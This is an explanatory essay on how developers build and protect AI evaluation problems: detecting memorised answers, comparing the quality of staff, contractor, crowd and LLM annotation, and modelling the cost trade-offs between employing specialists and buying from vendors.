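Changing the numbers in a problem can show whether a model has memorised the answer. In the running example, raising the acid's concentration from 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁸ moles per litre changes the correct pH from 6.98 to 6.94. A model that still answers 6.98 has probably seen the original. The developer can also give each reviewer a version with a different concentration, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Neither method detects a model that learned the whole solution from a leaked problem and can adapt it.

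Replacing old problems works better but costs more. If a problem takes four hours to write and another four to re-solve, replacing 250 a year costs $120,000 at $60 an hour. Scores from different years are comparable only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so some old problems have to stay in the test for comparison.

An outside grader removes part of the conflict of interest, but a grader that depends on one developer's money can have a conflict of its own. Testing a model also exposes the test problems, because the grader usually has to send them to the developer's computers. Epoch AI avoided this with a DeepSeek model by running it through another company, Fireworks, which is possible only when the developer lets others host its model.

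Mathematicians can go further by testing models on problems that nobody has solved, which have no answer key to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so there is no human grader to influence. In the first run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

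The Lean requirement adds difficulty that has little to do with mathematical insight. An 18-page AI proof of another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines in Lean. Solutions will also enter later models' training data, so Epoch AI plans to compare those models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

Most chemistry questions have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. The closest substitute is to ask models to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet. The answer can't leak beforehand, but someone has to pay for the laboratory work, and a badly run experiment would produce a wrong reference answer.

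## Choosing between staff, contractors and a mix

A developer choosing between its own chemists and an expert network wants to know which makes fewer mistakes on the same work. Researchers have compared several kinds of annotator, but the annotators usually differed in skill, which hides any effect of being staff or contractors.

### Experts, students, crowd workers and models

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, collected four sets of labels for the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. One set came from an expert, a doctoral student with experience of the task. For the other three, each sentence's labels were decided by majority vote among three crowd workers from Prolific, three students, or five runs of Google's Gemma 3 model. The simpler of the two labelling tasks was to identify what the reviewer was judging,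 such as the food or the service, and whether the opinion was positive or negative. The harder task also involved marking the exact words that named it.

They then trained models on each set and tested them on 924 other sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled. The table shows the agreement within each group and the scores of one of the models, LLaMA 3.1. All figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when labels are missing or wrong.

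| | Crowd workers | Students | Gemma 3 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, simpler task | 79.0 | 63.4 | 97.2 | – |
| Agreement, harder task | 32.4 | 50.5 | 90.2 | – |
| Trained model, simpler task | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Trained model, harder task | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

On the simpler task, the model scored about the same regardless of whose labels it was trained on. On the harder one, it scored six points higher with the expert's labels than with those of the crowd workers, who often marked too many words. The students' low agreement on the simpler task came largely from two people who misread the guidelines and marked everything a sentence didn't mention as neutral.

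The design favours the expert somewhat, because the expert had helped make the original dataset and started from its labels, changing or removing only 102 of 1,435. On the harder task, the only significant overall difference reported is between crowd workers and students.

Nakamura and colleagues had doctoral students, 165 crowd workers and models classify political texts. Recent models agreed with the students more than the crowd workers did, whether or not the students agreed much among themselves. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models' alpha with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The students knew political science but hadn't practised these tasks, so a trained team might have set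 a higher standard.

Crowd workers did better in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), a study of hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. The researchers recruited eight people on Prolific and kept the six who passed a qualification stage. At least three of them judged each of 1,200 comments, and an outside expert then judged 120 of these without seeing their answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3 percent (95 percent interval: 81 to 93), and on 96.3 percent of the comments where the workers were unanimous. The expert's average kappa with individual workers was 0.65, higher than the workers' average of 0.47 with one another.

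A vote among a few carefully chosen non-experts can therefore come close to an expert's judgement. The vote cost about 8 cents per label, compared with a tenth of a cent for GPT-5.2. Small classifiers trained on about 25,000 of GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost. People still labelled the test set.

Professional background may matter even less for judgments of taste. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) collected ratings of chart quality from 603 people, 41 percent of whom worked in data visualisation or analysis. The professionals were somewhat more consistent, but the difference was limited once quality checks were applied and the answers combined.

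Voting helps less in chemistry, because it can't supply knowledge that none of the voters has. These studies support paying for skill on hard tasks and saving money on easy ones, but they don't show whether a developer should employ a skilled chemist or hire the same chemist by the project.

### The same skill under a different contract

To measure the effect of employing annotators rather than contracting them, a researcher would have to give equally skilled annotators the same task and employ only some of them. No published annotation study seems to have done this. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It compares four companies that employ their annotators in shared offices with Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose workers are independent. All five suppliers received the same video images and instructions for outlining surgical instruments. The task needed care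 but no surgical training.

About 20 percent of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, compared with none from the companies. Images without severe errors were more than twice as common from every company as from Mechanical Turk. The companies also charged less, between 24.5 and 81.5 percent of the Mechanical Turk price. The researchers had used only Mechanical Turk workers who had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a 98 percent acceptance rate.

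The result favours organised employment over an anonymous crowd, but it doesn't isolate the effect of employment, because the companies also chose their own annotators, put them in small teams and gave them an experienced supervisor. An expert network that interviews and tests its contractors also differs a good deal from Mechanical Turk.

The companies' own reviewers, who could see and change each annotator's outline, contributed surprisingly little. With the fuller instructions, their reviews made no difference to the median accuracy at two companies and improved it by less than 2 percent at the others. Most severe errors remained. A reviewer who starts from someone else's outline may accept it too readily, as may a chemist who reads a solution instead of solving the problem.

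Medicine has better evidence on equally skilled workers, because temporary and permanent doctors have the same qualifications. *Comparing the clinical practice and prescribing safety of locum and permanent doctors* (Grigoroglou, Walshe and colleagues, 2024) analysed 13.7 million consultations with family doctors in England. Temporary doctors, called locums, prescribed antibiotics in 10.6 percent of their consultations and permanent doctors in 9.0 percent. Locums also ordered fewer tests and made fewer referrals. But the researchers found no evidence of a difference on eight of eleven measures of prescribing safety, and they concluded that locums' performance wasn't systematically different. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to patients, though the analysis adjusted for age, illness and other characteristics.

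Locum doctors seem to know less about the workplace than permanent doctors do. In *The use of locum doctors in the NHS*, a survey of English hospital and other health trusts, 82 percent of respondents said locums were about as good as permanent doctors at avoiding prescribing errors. However, half said continuity of care was worse with locums, and 31 percent said locums followed local policies and guidelines less well. In *Locum doctor working and quality and safety*, an interview study of 130 people, including patients and locums, participants described familiarity with the organisation as essential to safe care.

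The evidence on nurses is similar. *Temporary Nurse Staffing in the Context of Nursing Shortages* (Pappa, Giga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and found no consistent disadvantage from temporary status itself. Results depended more on orientation, familiarity with local systems and how heavily the hospital relied on temporary staff. Hospitals often bring in temporary nurses when they are already short-staffed, so these nurses can appear to cause problems that existed before they arrived. A developer that uses contractors mainly for rushed orders could similarly blame them for problems caused by the rush when it compares them with its staff.

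### When to make and when to buy

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying everything by contract costs money. Buyers have to find suppliers, bargain with them and enforce contracts, so a firm does a job itself when that is cheaper. Oliver Williamson later worked out when to expect this. According to *Economic governance*, the Nobel Prize's summary of his work for general readers, firms tend to bring an activity in-house when it is complex or non-standard and when the two sides depend on each other, often because one has equipment or knowledge that is worth little elsewhere. For example, a coal-burning power station next to a mine is about six times more likely than others to be fully integrated with a mine.

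A developer can hire a chemist by the hour because a chemist's knowledge of acids is useful to any buyer. But the chemist has to learn how that developer gives partial credit, which takes time and is useful nowhere else. Quality is also hard to specify in a contract. When a question about partial credit comes up, a manager can settle it for staff at once, but a vendor may reply that the order didn't mention it and charge extra to change the rubrics. The theory therefore favours employing staff when the developer has its own rules for the work and can't specify quality in advance, and contracting the work out when the developer's needs are brief and varied.

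Williamson thought the main drawback of in-house work was that managers can abuse their authority. Meta's decision to draft engineers into data labelling shows how this can happen. Orosz (2026) writes in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* that the company had previously trusted its engineers to do good work. According to Stan, an employee hijacked a livestream open to thousands of staff to insult an executive, and the chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Kanchwala reported in *'Most People Find The Work Soul-Crushing'* that Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged the distress in an internal memo. None of these accounts gives an error rate for the engineers' labels, but an employee who hates a project may stay and do it badly, whereas a contractor can turn it down.

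### What a usable problem costs

A simple model with invented numbers can show when staff are cheaper. A specialist on staff costs $180,000 a year, including benefits, equipment and management, and is available for 1,700 hours, so each hour costs $106 if the developer uses them all. A vendor charges $150 an hour, which covers the contractor's pay and the vendor's costs and profit. Both rates are well above the $60 wage in the earlier examples because they include more than wages. Each problem takes four hours, and the yield is 90 percent for staff and 70 percent for the vendor.

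The cost of a usable problem is

hourly cost × hours per problem / (share of paid hours used × yield).

When staff are fully occupied, each usable problem costs 106 × 4 / 0.9, or $471. The vendor charges only for hours worked, so each of its usable problems costs 150 × 4 / 0.7, or $857. If the developer has work for its specialist only half the time, the staff cost doubles to $942. Staff are cheaper when the developer uses more than 471/857, or about 55 percent, of their time.

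Because the salary is fixed, the specialist is cheaper than the vendor only if they produce more than 210 usable problems a year (180,000/857).

| Staff yield | Vendor yield | Staff cost if fully used | Vendor cost | Staff cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $471 | $1,200 | 39% use |
| 90% | 70% | $471 | $857 | 55% use |
| 90% | 90% | $471 | $667 | 71% use |
| 70% | 90% | $605 | $667 | 91% use |

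The yields are the weakest part of the model, because no published comparison supports a higher yield for staff, let alone one 20 points higher. A developer should measure yields on its own orders.

Inspection makes a low yield more expensive, because someone has to check the rejected problems too. If a staff chemist spends four hours re-solving each problem, a usable problem costs $941 from staff writers whose time is fully used and $1,462 from the vendor. The developer then has to use about 47 percent of its writers' time, down from 55 percent, for staff to cost no more than the vendor.

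Careless inspection has the opposite effect. If 10 percent of the staff's problems and 30 percent of the vendor's are faulty, and the inspector misses half of the faulty ones, the apparent yields rise to 95 and 85 percent. The vendor's price seems to fall to $706 per usable problem, but nearly 18 percent of the accepted vendor problems are faulty, compared with about 5 percent of those from staff. A developer that compares only prices and acceptance rates will underestimate the cost of the less accurate supplier.

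### Rare specialties and uneven demand

Rare specialties reverse the result even with the higher staff yield. Suppose a developer wants a test on the scale of OpenAI's GDPval, with 30 usable problems in each of 44 fields. At four hours a problem, each specialist would have 133 hours of work, or 8 percent of a working year. Employing 44 specialists for the year would cost $7.9 million, or $6,000 per problem, while the vendor would charge $1.1 million in total.

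Most of that difference comes from paying for a whole year. If a specialist accepted a part-time job of 133 hours of work and 80 hours of training, all paid at $106 an hour, each usable problem would cost $753. That is $104 less than the vendor's price, but recruitment costs of just over $3,100 per person would cancel the saving. Some specialists might take such a job alongside their regular one.

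A developer can also give idle staff work in a neighbouring field. Suppose an organic chemist writes physical chemistry problems and only half of them are usable. Each usable problem costs $847, about the same as one from the vendor, but the extra cost is close to zero if the chemist would otherwise have been idle. A physical chemist still has to check the problems to find the faulty ones.

A mix of staff and contractors works better when demand changes during the year. For example, a developer might need 100 usable problems a month for nine months and 300 a month for the other three. One employee produces about 32 a month.

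| Workforce | Cost for the year |
|---|---|
| Ten employees, enough for the busiest months | $1.80 million |
| Vendor only | $1.54 million |
| Four employees, with the vendor for the rest | $1.16 million |
| Three employees, with the vendor for the rest | $1.10 million |

Three employees have work almost all the time. A fourth would have enough to do only 35 percent of the time, below the 55 percent needed to justify a salary. If the developer knows what it will need in the busy months, its staff can write some of the problems early, which can make a fourth employee worthwhile. Writing early works badly for stumpers, since a newer model may solve them before the developer uses them.

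### Staff who write the rules and settle disputes

Employees can write the guidelines, teach contractors what the developer wants and settle disagreements, while contractors do most of the work, including writing the problems. Alibaba used a similar arrangement to correct Humanity's Last Exam. Two outside teams proposed changes, and Alibaba's own experts chose between them.

Several experiments suggest that clear instructions are a good use of staff time. Rädsch and colleagues compared 168 words of instructions with a 961-word version that included pictures. Annotators given the longer version did far better than those given the shorter one, even after a reviewer had corrected the work of those with the shorter version. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), an experiment with 307 people who labelled images, found that clear rules and higher pay improved performance.

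Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one of their 14 studies, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the students (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The students had written the new rules and seen the same texts before, which may explain some of the gain. Two of the older, smaller models did worse with the longer rules.

Suppose a staff chemist spends 80 hours improving the guidelines, at a cost of about $8,500, and the vendor's yield rises from 70 to 80 percent. The cost of 1,000 usable problems then falls by $107,000. Even a rise to 71 percent would save about $12,000, more than the cost of the chemist's time.

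The guidelines improve most if staff keep revising them after the project starts. For their test set, Donhauser and colleagues had two annotators label about 185 sentences at a time, then discuss their disagreements and refine the guidelines. Agreement on the harder task rose from 63 in the first batch to 77 in the fifth. A developer could order 50 problems, revise the guidelines and then order the next 50.

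Settling disputes also takes relatively little time. In the earlier example of independent re-solving, two chemists gave different answers to 278 of 1,000 problems. At an hour each, one employee could settle them in about seven weeks for $29,000. But staff who only settle disputes never see the problems where both contractors give the same wrong answer, so they should also solve a random sample of the problems the contractors agreed on.

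### A core of returning contractors

A developer can get some of the benefits of staff by asking for the same contractors each time. Klie and colleagues note that project managers usually know individually hired contractors by name and can manage them more closely than crowd workers. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that experienced crowd workers produced better labels than inexperienced ones, though even the experienced workers were less consistent than models. Some of the difference between experienced and inexperienced workers may exist because bad workers leave sooner.

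*SQuALITY* (2022), a collection of summaries of long documents, used 11 freelancers and 7 undergraduates on long-term contracts, most of whom wrote 20 to 40 responses. To choose the freelancers, the researchers paid Upwork workers for a trial task and hired the best third. The freelancers earned $13 for each piece of writing and $8 for each review, with possible bonuses. The students' employment contracts didn't allow the same bonuses, so the researchers occasionally checked their work by hand.

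If experience raises the usable share of a contractor's problems from 70 to 80 percent, the developer can pay up to $171 an hour instead of $150 without paying more per usable problem. It could use the extra $21 to guarantee the contractor some work each month. The contract with the vendor should require the same people to return, because the vendor may otherwise send whoever is free. However, a court is more likely to see a long relationship with guaranteed hours as employment.

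A vendor that employs its annotators may still not keep them for long. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), a field study of annotation work, found that firms were moving from crowd work to full-time employees but kept many of them only briefly, partly to refresh the pool. Customers knew little about who the annotators were or how they worked.

### Two vendors and a blind audit

Splitting an order between two vendors gives each a reason to do well if the better one gets more of the next order. The developer can mix the vendors' problems together and have outside chemists re-solve a sample without telling them which vendor supplied each problem. It should also keep the audit secret from the vendors so they don't assign their best people to it. Rädsch and colleagues kept their audit secret by sending their images through a software company's ordinary projects. They found that a higher price didn't mean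 better review, so a developer can't just trust the more expensive vendor.

A single audit can reliably detect only large differences between vendors. If the true yields are 70 and 90 percent, checking 100 problems from each vendor gives about a 95 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If they are 70 and 80 percent, the chance is only about 37 percent, and raising it to 80 percent would take about 290 problems from each. Instead of paying for one large audit, the developer can combine the results of smaller audits from several orders.

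Two vendors can still share errors, since the same chemist may work for both. Splitting the order also means explaining the project twice, which is hard to justify for an order of 50 problems.

A developer can also run the project itself and use vendors only to find people. *Surge AI Enables Internal Recruitment*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, describes tools that let AI labs set up review projects and send tasks to their own annotators or to experts from a marketplace. The lab avoids part of the vendor's markup but has to train people, check their work and replace those who leave. Sacra adds that large labs still use outside vendors for wider coverage and second opinions.

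### The best case for each form

Staff are most useful to a developer that needs chemistry problems all year and keeps changing its requirements for them. A new rubric rule might depend on how an unreleased model behaved last week, which the developer won't want to explain to a vendor that also works for its rivals. It can explain the rule to an employee, who can remember it for the next order. This only works if the employee stays long enough, and many jobs at xAI didn't last that long.

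Contractors are the natural choice for a one-time test across 44 occupations, or for problems that only a practising surgeon could write. In both cases, the developer mainly needs knowledge the experts already have, and can describe the product well enough for an outsider to make it. Vendors with their own employees suit large amounts of routine work, such as outlining instruments in thousands of images. This work doesn't require a doctorate, and supervision prevents spam.

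A developer that is new to a field can buy problems from a contractor network first and decide about hiring later. Suppose it orders 200 chemistry problems, has independent chemists re-solve all of them, and finds that 140 are usable. The vendor's true rate of usable problems is then probably between 63 and 76 percent. If the rate for staff would be 90 percent, they become cheaper than the vendor once work fills somewhere between 50 and 60 percent of their time. A developer with enough chemistry work to fill three quarters of a year could then offer a job to the contractor with the highest rate of usable problems, if the network's contract allows it.
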